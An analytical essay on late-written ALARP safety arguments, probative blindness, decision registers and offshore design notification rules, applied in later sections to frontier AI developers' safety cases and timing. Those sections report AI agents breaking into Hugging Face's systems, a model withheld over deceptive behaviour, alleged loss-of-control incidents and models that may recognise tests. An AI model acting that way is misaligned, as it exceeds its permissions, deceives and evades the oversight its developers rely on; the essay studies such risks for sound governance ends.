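The value of a favourable ALARP demonstration depends on how often the process behind it would have approved a bad design. Let p be the probability, before anyone reads the demonstration, that the design is adequate. Let a be the share of adequate designs that the process passes, and b the share of inadequate ones. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

P(adequate | passed) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

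Suppose a regulator knows from experience that 70% of designs are adequate. One company's process passes every adequate design and 95% of the inadequate ones. Another company's process passes 95% of the adequate designs but only 40% of the inadequate ones. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 designs under each process.

| (illustrative) | Process that passes nearly everything | Process that often fails bad designs |
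|---|---|---|
| Adequate designs passed, out of 700 | 700 | 665 |
| Inadequate designs passed, out of 300 | 285 | 120 |
| All designs passed | 985 | 785 |
| Chance that a passed design is adequate | 71% | 85% |

A pass from the first process raises the regulator's confidence by one percentage point, which hardly justifies writing the document. A pass from the second raises it by 15 points, even though that process wrongly fails 35 adequate designs.

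Even an honest analyst can end up with a process like the first. Suppose there are ten defensible ways to model a hazard, and each independently has a 25% chance of passing an inadequate design. If the analyst tries them in turn until one passes the design, the chance that it will pass is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Real models share data and assumptions, so the figure would normally be lower. Mayo objects to the same practice in statistics, where a researcher who looks at enough possible correlations will find some by chance.

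The formula does not include the date of the demonstration. A late review that fails 60% of inadequate designs is as informative as an early one that does the same. But the regulator seldom knows a and b, and can then use the date as evidence about them. Suppose that 80% of late demonstrations come from the first process, compared with 30% of early ones. A pass would then raise confidence to about 73% if the demonstration was late and 80% if it was early. Once the regulator finds out which process the company used, the date provides no further information.

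### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people more confidence than is justified by what it adds to their knowledge of real problems. In the example, a favourable report from the first process supports only 71% confidence that the design is adequate, so a director who reads it and becomes 95% sure has been misled in this way.

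They looked for cases in the official reports on four disasters or serious failures. One report concerned the Boeing 787, whose lithium-ion batteries failed on two aircraft in January 2013. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had driven a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that the failure would not spread to other cells. It had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature or on the final design. Other companies then relied on the result in their own analyses. Boeing's safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 hours.

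At NASA, a calculation supported a decision to keep flying the space shuttle after insulating foam had broken off its fuel tank on several flights. Before a launch in 2002, a report gave a 99% probability that no foam would come off the same area. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of a loss as flights without one. On the next mission, foam struck *Columbia* and the shuttle broke up on re-entry. Investigators then estimated the probability of losing foam from that area at 10%, ten times the 1% implied by the report.

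The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. Pressure rose in the drill pipe, which meant the cement had failed. The crew explained this away as a "bladder effect", repeated the test in a different pipe, and accepted the reading there, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The test would have failed if the crew had applied its criteria strictly. Rae and Alexander class part of what the crew did as post-hoc rationalisation, by which they mean changing the standard after seeing the result.

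Rae and Alexander suggest that blindness is more likely when it is hard to respond to bad news. If a company has no time or money left to fix a problem, its analysts may work as diligently as before but put their effort into supporting what everyone already believes. This would explain why bad designs tend to pass more often when the analysis is late. They acknowledge that this is a hypothesis. They had only four cases, all chosen because something had gone badly wrong, and did not compare them with projects that had ended well.

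The battery test also shows that running a test early does not make its result reliable. GS Yuasa ran the test in 2006, in time for the result to influence the design of the battery's enclosure, but the result was misleading.

### Reasons supplied after a decision

Courts that review government decisions are stricter about reasons given after the decision than courts that try safety offences. In the United States, the Chenery rule, named after a 1943 Supreme Court case, bars an agency from defending a decision with reasons it thought of later. If the reasons it gave at the time are inadequate, the court normally sends the matter back, and the agency may reach the same result for better reasons. In England, under *Ermakov*, a 1995 Court of Appeal case, judges may accept later evidence that clarifies an authority's reasons, but they are reluctant to let the authority replace them.

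The two areas of law differ because the courts have different jobs. Parliament or Congress has given the choice to the agency, so a judge who upheld the agency's decision for a reason it never considered would be making the choice instead. The people affected also need the real reasons to challenge the decision. In a safety prosecution, the court decides for itself whether the company could reasonably have done more, which it can do without knowing what the managers were thinking.

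A safety regulator reading an ALARP demonstration is somewhere in between, because it can form its own view of the plant but depends on the dutyholder's search for safer options. It could therefore apply the Chenery rule in part, accepting only the dutyholder's original reasons as evidence of how well it chose the design, but also considering later reasons when judging whether the plant is safe enough to run. Applying the whole rule would be a mistake, because a dutyholder might then have to rebuild a safe plant just because it had explained the design badly. Sending the decision back would also achieve less than it does in administrative law, since a dutyholder reconsidering a finished plant can cite the cost of rework as a reason not to change it.

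### Conditions for a legitimate reconstruction

A regulator could reasonably accept an argument written afterwards if it met four conditions.

The writer has to state that the argument was written after the design was chosen, and when the company chose it. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, discuss a scientist who gathers data first and then pretends to have predicted them, and quote the view that this is "akin to fabricating experimental results". A company gains in a similar way if it lets a regulator believe that a late demonstration was written before the decision. With the illustrative figures above, the regulator would be 80% confident when it should be 73% confident.

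The document should also report the options that the team rejected at the time. Parnas and Clements rearranged the history of a design, but their policy was to record every alternative they had considered and why they rejected it. Someone reconstructing a decision years later can look for these in old drawings, emails and cost estimates, and should list separately any options that nobody thought of until afterwards. Where the reason for a rejection is lost, the writer should say so and not supply one. People and language models can both sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choices, and a plausible guess is hard to distinguish from a memory.

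It must also have been possible for the analysis to conclude that the design should change. The company can help ensure this by fixing the disproportion factor, the failure data and the value of preventing a death before anyone does the calculation, and by writing down what result would lead it to change the design. This is only a partial safeguard, because an experienced analyst may know roughly what the result will be. A better sign is that the same team, using the same method, has recently recommended an expensive change that the company did not want to make.

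Finally, the company must still be able to change the system, with money set aside and a manager who has the authority to spend it. The change might be a redesign, a limit on operating pressure or, in the worst case, closure. HSE says a measure may be reasonably practicable during a planned maintenance shutdown even if it would not justify a special one. Suppose a valve costs £150,000 to buy and fit, a special shutdown would cost another £2 million, and the gross disproportion test sets a ceiling of £600,000. The company may refuse to fit the valve today, but it has to fit it at the next planned shutdown. A late demonstration is wrong if it rejects the valve without taking the maintenance schedule into account.

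An argument can meet these conditions for one decision and fail them for another. When Lyse analysed its LNG plant at Risavika during construction, it could still automate the shutdown system, and did. But by then the analysis could do little to test the choice of a site beside a ferry terminal. A regulator would have been right to rely on the analysis when judging the shutdown system and to give it almost no weight when judging the site.

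## Recording options and reasons while the design is still open

Anyone reconstructing an old decision depends on the surviving records, so it helps if the company wrote down its options as it rejected them. British law imposes no explicit general duty to do this, though HSE doubts that a company could show ALARP without mentioning the options it discarded. A company that keeps no such record may therefore break no rule at the time, but discover the gap years later when somebody asks for its reasons. Oil & Gas UK is firmer in its guidance, asking companies to record every risk-related decision and justify both the options they rejected and those they implemented. One reason it gives is that engineers who later modify the plant will need to know why it was designed that way.

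### An entry in a decisions register

A table with a row for each decision is a simple way to keep this record. Stephens and Round give a template with seven columns, shown below as rows. The facts come from a worked example by Oil & Gas UK, in which an operator connects a new well to an existing platform and must decide whether to fit a valve on the seabed. The reference number, the sources, the division into three options and the action are invented.

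| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference number | 014 |
| ALARP topic | Stopping the flow if the riser, the part of the pipeline that climbs to the platform, fails |
| Source reference | Pipeline option study and platform QRA |
| Options considered | (1) No seabed valve, relying on valves at the wellhead 8 km away. (2) A seabed valve. (3) A seabed valve with a spare actuator, the device that opens and closes it |
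| Summary of argument | Without a seabed valve, the pipeline adds 4 in 100,000 to a worker's yearly risk of death, which is already 3 in 10,000. North Sea practice varies. Flames could reach the underside of the crew's refuge and the nearby lifeboats. Cost-benefit analysis shows that a valve is reasonably practicable, but replacing it after a failure would be expensive |
| Decision reached | Option 3 |
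| Actions raised | Pipeline engineer to add the valve and spare actuator to the specification |

Even without the valve, a worker's total risk would be about 3.4 in 10,000 a year, roughly a third of the upper limit. An analyst looking for a reason to leave the valve out could have cited that figure, or a similar riser on the same platform that has no valve. The entry explains why neither was enough to justify leaving it out.

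It also helps to make this decision before laying the pipeline. Oil & Gas UK warns that fitting such a valve to an existing line can put divers at risk.

The template has no date column, so a reader cannot tell whether an entry was written during the option study or after the design freeze. It would also help to record what new information would reopen the decision and what each option was expected to cost at the time, so that a reviewer could later judge the decision against those estimates.

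### Trying the register on a real project

Stephens and Round had seen late assessments fail because records were missing, good measures had already been ruled out, or teams defended their earlier choices. They suspected that companies' own ALARP procedures contributed to these failures. Many of the procedures were complicated, relied heavily on cost-benefit analysis and were meant for safety specialists. Design engineers concluded that ALARP was somebody else's job, and the expense encouraged companies to do as little ALARP work as possible.

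They tried a simpler procedure on an oil and gas project run by Amec Foster Wheeler, the engineering contractor where Round worked. The project was in FEED, the front-end design stage, when many major choices were still open. The procedure covered every design decision in which safety was a significant consideration, and the engineers had a one-page chart to follow.

An engineer choosing between options first asked whether they differed significantly in safety. If they did not, the engineer could choose on other grounds. If they did, choosing the inherently safest one removed the need for an ALARP assessment. An engineer who preferred a less safe option had to check that it met good practice, then record why they had not chosen the safest. Estimates of cost and risk had to be only precise enough to distinguish the options, and the engineer could ignore anything common to all of them.

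The safety team looked for safety issues in the engineers' weekly meetings and questions, and in a workshop on improving the project's value, rather than only waiting for completed forms.

At the end, Stephens and Round found that the design disciplines had raised about 70% of the decisions in the register. The engineers had mostly done this by asking the safety team informally or mentioning the issue in a study report, rather than by following the paperwork. Only 11% of the items needed a detailed assessment. In many cases nobody could say which option was inherently safest, but wherever the safest option was clear, the project had adopted it. Stephens and Round also checked the register against a list of key decisions that the project's engineers had kept separately, and found no safety-related decision missing from the register.

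They compared the pilot with two oil and gas projects by other contractors:

| Project | Stage | When decisions were assessed | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | FEED | During design | Design engineers and the safety team |
| Onshore project | Detailed engineering, procurement and construction | At the end | Not described, beyond "traditional" assessment |
| Offshore project | Detailed design | During design | Safety team only |

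Design engineers raised more of the issues in the pilot than in the other projects. The results also suggested that early assessment reduced the use of cost-benefit analysis and gave teams more opportunity to change the design, for example by adopting inherently safer features.

The comparison cannot show how much of this was due to the procedure. A FEED team has more freedom to change a design than a team doing detailed engineering, whichever procedure it follows. Stephens and Round acknowledge this difference and say that their results can never be definitive. They also had a stake in the pilot they were evaluating. A better trial would use the old and new procedures on similar projects at the same stage, and ask outsiders to look for reasonably practicable measures that each team had missed.

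They found that when a design study recommended an option, the ALARP assessment almost always confirmed it. This could mean that the designers had considered safety properly from the start, or that the assessors approved whatever reached them. The inherently safest option was often chosen, which favours the first explanation, but that evidence also depends on the evaluators' own judgement.

The procedure in the chart also works only if somebody checks the list for missing options. An engineer at the invented chemical plant who listed two flammable solvents and chose the safer one would need no ALARP assessment, even if a third solvent, left off the list, could not burn.

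### Telling the regulator before the design is final

A register may stay within the company, but offshore operators in Britain and Australia must also send the regulator a design notification while they can still change the design. It describes the new production installation they plan to build.

In Britain, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require the operator to send the notification before it submits its field development plan. The operator must leave enough time to take account of comments that arrive within three months. The notification must include a summary of the other design options the operator considered.

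Australia relied mainly on voluntary discussions until its own scheme came into force on 12 June 2025. NOPSEMA's *Design Notification Guidance* (2025) explains that without early contact, the regulator and operator often spend a long time at the safety case stage establishing whether existing decisions are ALARP, when they could have dealt with those decisions easily and more cheaply during design.

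| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| When the notification is due | Before the field development plan | In time to influence the final design decision, and before construction |
| What it covers about other options | A summary | A summary, with the criteria and process used to choose |
| Time for comments | Up to three months | 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for more information |
| What the regulator sends back | Comments, or a statement that it has none | Comments on anything that may affect safety |
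| What the operator does with the comments | Takes them into account in the safety case | Includes them in the safety case and explains its response |

The Australian operator must give reasons if it does not follow a comment from the regulator, according to the Minister for Resources' *Explanatory Statement* (2024). A later reader can therefore see what the regulator asked for and how the company responded.

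NOPSEMA has no power to accept or reject a notification, but it can refuse the safety case that follows. In its slides for an industry briefing, *DNS and VANS* (2025), NOPSEMA said that an operator must change the design if that is the only way to address one of the regulator's comments and reduce the risk to ALARP. NOPSEMA would not accept an argument that the change had become too costly.

This would remove the incentive to delay, but the slides are not law. The regulations let an operator give reasons for not following a comment, and the explanatory statement does not exclude cost as a reason, so an operator might dispute NOPSEMA's position.

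The scheme also starts later in a project than the government first proposed. A draft of the regulations called for submission "during concept select phase", as quoted in Australian Energy Producers' *Input to the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024). The trade association supported early engagement but objected to this timing. It said companies at that stage would not have chosen their materials or set detailed standards for safety equipment, and might not know who would operate the installation. It added that companies cancel or rethink many projects at this point, which would waste the time they and the regulator had spent on the submissions.

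The association recommended submission during FEED instead. It also recommended submission before the company commits to a concept. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because the association itself says that companies have normally selected a concept before FEED begins.

The final regulations do not include the phrase about concept selection. Under NOPSEMA's guidance, a notification is due only after the company has chosen a single concept, such as a fixed platform or a floating production vessel, and preferably before it has done much FEED. NOPSEMA can then question the layout while it is still fairly cheap to change. It also learns why the company rejected other concepts, but it can comment only after that choice.

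Many later decisions fall outside the scheme. A company altering an existing installation needs to notify NOPSEMA only if the installation's function changes, so it could add compressors without notification to a platform that already processes petroleum. The scheme also excludes subsea tiebacks, like the pipeline in the register entry, and designs on which the company took its final decision before 12 June 2025. The company's own records matter more for these decisions, although it may still have to submit a revised safety case.

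Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, relies more on its inspectors' expectations, which include a comparison of options from the safest down. Its 2014 principles, which Stephens and Round reproduce, also rank types of protection. Passive measures come first because they need neither a control system nor human action. Automatic equipment is next, followed by equipment that somebody has to operate, then administrative rules, and finally measures that limit the harm after an accident. A designer can use this ranking before anyone has calculated an accident frequency. For example, a wall that contains a spill ranks above a valve that closes automatically, which ranks above one that an operator must close.

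### The American rule on impact statements

American environmental law once had an explicit rule against late justification. Federal agencies must prepare an environmental impact statement before taking major actions that would significantly affect the environment. Regulations issued in 1978 by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, required agencies to use the statement to assess proposed actions "rather than justifying decisions already made".

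Another of the Council's rules generally barred agencies from taking any action that would limit the choice of reasonable alternatives before they had issued a formal decision. This would be the more useful rule for a safety regulator to copy, because managers can deny that they had already made up their minds, but a regulator can check when a contract for one layout was signed. The rule would also prevent a company from running up the cost of undoing such a contract.

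The Council withdrew all these regulations in April 2025. The National Environmental Policy Act itself still requires agencies to consider alternatives, but each agency now follows its own procedures, so the protection against early commitment may vary. In May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of impact statements, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. That is likely to make a thin list of alternatives harder to challenge.

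The American rules required an agency to study the alternatives before deciding, but not to choose the least harmful one, so they required less than ALARP does.

### Records written for show

A team that has already chosen layout C can still fill in a register as though the choice were open. It can list layouts A and B, give a plausible reason for rejecting each, and send the regulator a neat summary.

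A team can prevent later backdating by sending a copy of its options register every week to an archive that it cannot edit. The time stamp proves that an entry existed by then, but not that the decision was still open. To check that, a reviewer has to compare the entry with contracts, purchase orders and drawings. Suppose the company ordered foundations on 3 March for a control room beside the process, and the register records the rejection of a distant control room on 20 March. The entry is correctly dated, but the team wrote it after the decision.

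Missing entries are harder to spot than late ones. A reviewer can look for them as Stephens and Round did, by comparing the register with a list that somebody else kept. If one safety decision in ten is missing from the register, a random check of 30 decisions from the other list has about a 96% chance of finding at least one omission. This works only if the other list is complete, and neither list will include a decision that two managers made in an informal conversation.

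### Early estimates and early advice

Companies can reasonably object that early analyses are too coarse to support a firm decision. Suppose a safer layout costs £2 million more, and engineers estimate that it would prevent between 0.02 and 0.5 deaths over the plant's life. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is six, the most the company can be required to spend is between £240,000 and £6 million. The extra £2 million falls within that range, so the estimate is too vague to justify refusing the safer layout.

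The safer layout is reasonably practicable if it would prevent more than about 0.17 deaths, because at that point the limit reaches £2 million. The engineers can record this threshold in the register before doing the detailed analysis, and keep both layouts open until they know whether the safer one would exceed it. If they cannot wait, they can follow Oil & Gas UK's guidance, which favours replacing uncertain analysis with cautious assumptions. This makes the company more likely to adopt the safer layout. Norway's RISP project also showed that engineers can derive usable safety requirements from coarse models, at least for familiar designs.

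Some early decisions will turn out to be wrong or out of date. British operators must tell the regulator about material changes to the particulars in their notification. In Australia, NOPSEMA's *Design Notification Scheme Assessment* (2025) requires a new notification if the concept changes so fundamentally that the original information no longer holds. Smaller changes can go into the safety case. The danger is that a company makes several design changes, each too small to need a new notification, and never reconsiders the options it rejected at the start.

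Early advice can also make a regulator slower to object later. An official who read about a layout in 2026 and raised no concern may find it awkward to call the same layout unacceptable in 2029, and the company may have relied on that silence. HSE recognises part of this problem and tells inspectors to explain how far they are intervening in a design, because a company may otherwise assume that HSE has approved all of it. The British notification rules add to the problem, because a regulator with no comments must say so in writing and the operator can produce the letter years later.

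NOPSEMA stays more detached by commenting without giving approval. It also warns that its comments may not cover every aspect of the facility if the company leaves out key details, and that it could still reject the safety case later. A regulator could go further by listing in its reply what it did and did not examine, and by giving the safety case to a different assessor. The new assessor would know less about the project but would have no earlier judgement to defend. None of this guidance provides evidence on how often early advice makes regulators reluctant to object, so it is unclear whether using a new assessor is worth the lost knowledge.

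### Independent challenge

A register and a design notification share a weakness, which is that the design team decides what options to list. Someone who does not work for the project could help by reading the list before the company chooses a concept and asking what else might work. Similarly, NOPSEMA's guidance suggests that operators describe their technical and peer reviews and how the workforce took part in the design, for example by summarising the main workshops and who attended.

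An attendance list is easy to produce but is weak evidence that anybody listened. Stronger evidence would be an option that an outsider added and the design team then studied seriously, or a layout that changed because an offshore worker objected. In the Amec Foster Wheeler pilot, the safety team did some of this questioning, but it belonged to the same contractor as the designers. An outside challenger also needs the authority to hold up approval until the design team has answered. Otherwise the design team can enter the objection in the register, with the correct date, and carry on with the design it had already chosen.

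## Why frontier AI developers may be prone to writing the argument last

Frontier AI developers, like builders of offshore platforms, make many of their most expensive choices before anyone can measure how dangerous the result will be. AI developers write risk reports and have begun to write safety cases, but they can easily write them too late to affect the choices that are most expensive to undo.

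### From training plan to release

The developer first chooses the training data, model size and training method. Pretraining, which takes a lot of computing power, teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Employees start to use the model in their work, and finally the company releases it to customers.

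In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI divides a model's development and deployment into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Training is part of the research stage, so the first review comes after OpenAI has chosen the data and used most of the computing power.

Other OpenAI rules depend on what the model can do. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development. But nobody can measure a capability before the model has it, so if a model becomes Critical halfway through training, its safeguards will be late unless OpenAI predicted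 this.

| Stage | What becomes costly to change | What OpenAI requires or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and pretraining | Data, model size, training method | Safeguards if the model reaches Critical |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks and the way graders score them | Proposed in September 2026: safety documentation before a run continues |
| Internal use | Work that depends on the model, including data it generates for later models | Safety review beforehand |
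| Release | Customers' products, launch commitments, published copies of the model | Safety review beforehand, with safeguards in place if the model is High |

OpenAI's competitors may arrange the work differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that they typically call for evaluations during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting. An evaluation during training can supply early evidence, but it is not yet an argument that the developer chose a sensible way to train the model.

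### What a late argument can still change

Some safeguards cost about the same whenever the developer adds them. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system adds 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If that activity costs $10 million a month, monitoring costs $2 million a month, whether it starts immediately or half a year later. The extra cost of delay, L in the lock-in rule for fixed designs, is therefore close to zero. OpenAI extended the system late, to all use of its Astra model with tools, after deciding that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

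Access limits are also easy to add. A company can restrict a model to vetted customers the day before launch, so a risk report finished that week could still change who gets it. This differs from the chemical plant, where nobody can move the control room in the last week.

Adding containment late can delay research more than building it in from the start. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened the isolated environments in which it trains and tests models. Help Net Security reports that this took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research, and that many workloads stayed paused while engineers moved them. If OpenAI had built the stronger environments first, it would still have needed the engineering work, but it could have avoided much of the delay.

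Changing what the model has learned is usually harder still. Suppose removing dangerous material from the training data costs $2 million before a pretraining run that costs $200 million. If the gross disproportion test required the developer to spend up to $50 million on this measure, it would have to clean the data. Once the run is over, cleaning the data and repeating the run would cost $202 million, so the developer could refuse. It could still filter the model's answers, but somebody might find a way round the filter.

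Developers train new models often, which weakens the excuse that a measure is too expensive to add to a finished model. The same measure may be cheap in the next model, much as a plant can fit a valve at its next planned shutdown. But developers do not always start the next model from scratch. According to *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the AI commentator thezvi, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its deceptive behaviour but hoped to build later models on the same base. A flaw introduced in pretraining could pass to every model built on that base.

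Models can also affect their successors by generating training data or grading their answers. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that OpenAI has recommended that developers record such uses so they can undo the effects of a misaligned model (one that does not act as its developer intended). Without those records, a company that discovers a fault late may not know which other models to correct.

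The form of release also affects how late the argument can be written. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between offering a model through an online interface and publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company can add a filter to an online service after launch. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company cannot take them back, and users can remove any filter. For a developer that publishes weights, the argument is therefore useful only if it is written before publication.

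Developers also have a legitimate reason to write part of the argument late. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some employees a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. A complete safety case written before that trial could still have omitted those failures. Updating the argument after each stage is therefore better than finishing it early and leaving it unchanged.

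That excuse covers only part of the argument. Offshore designers can prefer a smaller gas inventory before they have a quantitative risk assessment, and an AI developer can ask whether a model needs detailed material on weapons before knowing exactly what the model would do with it.

### Thresholds, tests and arguments from the same company

British dutyholders also write their own safety cases, but the regulator publishes limits on risk and can reject the case. OpenAI sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges the results. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness whose duties, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), included developing threat models, running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards. Someone who controls all of these could get a model approved by changing any one of them, much as an analyst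 can justify a design by choosing the failure rates or the disproportion factor.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This separates the advice from the decision, but the leaders who can reject the advice are also responsible for the business.

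Developers can also move their thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had good reason to revise the framework, since much of it dated from 2023, and the company said it was also applying tougher safeguards. But a threshold is a weaker test if the company sets it after seeing the model's results. A reader could check for this by applying the old thresholds to the new models to see whether any verdict changes.

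Outsiders often lack the information to make such checks, much as someone reading an ALARP demonstration would without the design drawings. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI labs disclose so little about their tests, safeguards and governance that it is hard to verify their safety claims or establish who is liable for harm.

Where the safety staff sit in the company also affects timing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* notes that a safety team brought in at the end of development arrives after others have made many of the decisions that shaped the model. It adds that a team working alongside the builders may spot problems earlier but may be less able to oppose a release. In Stephens and Round's oil and gas pilot, designers raised issues with a separate safety team while the design could still change, which gave some of the benefits of both early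 involvement and independence.

ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

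Apollo's terms partly protect it. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the arrangement but objected that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

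Apollo's team will spend four months at OpenAI. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after launching its previous model, which suggests how quickly it can have a new one ready. An assessment that lasts longer than a release cycle can improve the next model, but it cannot test the decision to release the current one unless OpenAI waits for the results.

### Rivals and release dates

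David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier-model launches, resigned in 2026 and criticised the company's culture in an article for the Atlantic. According to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought it needed. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson was well placed to see how the reports fitted into the schedule, but he criticised the level of care, not when his team wrote the reports.

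Competition makes delay more expensive for an AI developer than for most industrial plants. An oil company can sell its postponed output later, but an AI developer's customers may not wait. Suppose a month's delay postpones $1 billion of revenue. If every customer waits, the developer loses only the interest, about $4 million at 5% a year. But if a tenth of its customers, worth $100 million a month, move to a competitor for a year, it loses $1.2 billion in revenue.

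A manager who expects to lose $1.2 billion from a month's delay can reject almost any safety measure that takes a month. Whether the company should count that loss is debatable, because most of it is another company's gain. A rule that made every developer wait would remove much of the loss.

OpenAI makes a similar argument. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, reports the company's view that pausing its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its pauses as competitively harmful, but any developer that stops alone does face the problem it describes.

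The problem gets worse as the standard of proof rises. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a powerful model has hidden aims, and want to reduce that to 0.5% before using it widely. By Bayes' theorem, they need evidence that is about 22 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones would pass a test, a pass is only three times as likely from a safe model. Three such tests would be enough if they were independent, but a model that can recognise one test may well recognise the others.

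Better evidence might take years of research, and a strong safety case would also have to show that a hostile state could not steal the model. A company that could not make such a case would have to stop until it could, and would probably lose its place among the leading developers. Its managers might conclude that stopping would be irresponsible, because less careful companies would carry on. Whether or not they were right, people who had already decided to continue would then be writing the safety case. Asking researchers to argue that a model is safe can also distract them from finding out how it might be dangerous, which was one of Haddon-Cave's complaints about aircraft safety cases.

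The pauses in 2026 count against the most pessimistic version of this argument. OpenAI stopped some of its training more than once, and InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining of new models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic said was independent of any safety incidents. Both companies were evidently willing to lose weeks, but that is weak evidence that either would accept the delay of several years that a strong safety case might require.

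Developers can also reduce the pressure by assuming in advance that a new model may be dangerous. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk in cybersecurity, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. A company that plans this way can build safeguards while it trains the model, and has less to lose from an unwelcome test result just before launch.

### Little good practice and few accidents to learn from

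AI developers have far fewer established good practices to cite than chemical companies do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the University of Oxford, treats traditional risk management as a useful framework for AI but focuses on unsolved problems. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, which may produce some agreed practices.

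Researchers have not settled what an AI safety case should look like. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) compare the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed with those in established safety-critical industries, and find that the methods differ. They want a safety case to run from development until after deployment. A company that starts writing its case when preparing to launch would not meet that standard, however strong the argument.

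The lack of established practice makes late arguments easier to defend, because a reviewer cannot point to a standard the company should have followed when it chose its training method. It also gives careful developers a legitimate reason for being late, since they may have to work out how to make the argument before they can write it.

Developers can learn little about the worst risks from accident records. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe. If the risk was the same each time, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was below about 14% per release. Each new model is also more capable than the last, so the record is even weaker evidence about the next release. A risk report could therefore put the chance at 1% or at one in a million, and either figure would be consistent with the record.

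Smaller incidents can provide some check on a developer's risk estimates. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Researchers could compare such incidents with the developer's earlier reports, much as railway analysts study trains that pass red signals without crashing. If a developer had reported that its agents were very unlikely to leave their test environment, and they then left it repeatedly, it would have reason to distrust the same report's estimates of rarer events.

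### When the law requires the document

The main legal deadlines fall at release. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to write a report on a model's risks before placing it on the European market. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, so a company could finish that report on the morning of the launch and still comply. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also ties its main duties to deployment.

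None of these three measures requires a finished risk argument before training begins. The Code does require signatories to assess risks during development and to proceed only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. One developer's framework, reproduced by METR (2025), applies that condition to development, market release and use, with safety margins that depend on how uncertain the assessment is.

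Internal use gets less attention, although a model can cause harm before any customer sees it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these can arrive after the use has begun. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says its processes for meeting the Californian and European rules cover models it has released, but cover internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight.

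European duties continue after release. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and to revising them if further training changes what a model can do, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This should keep a report current, but if a company trained its model on the wrong data, the next revision will also come after that decision.

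### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

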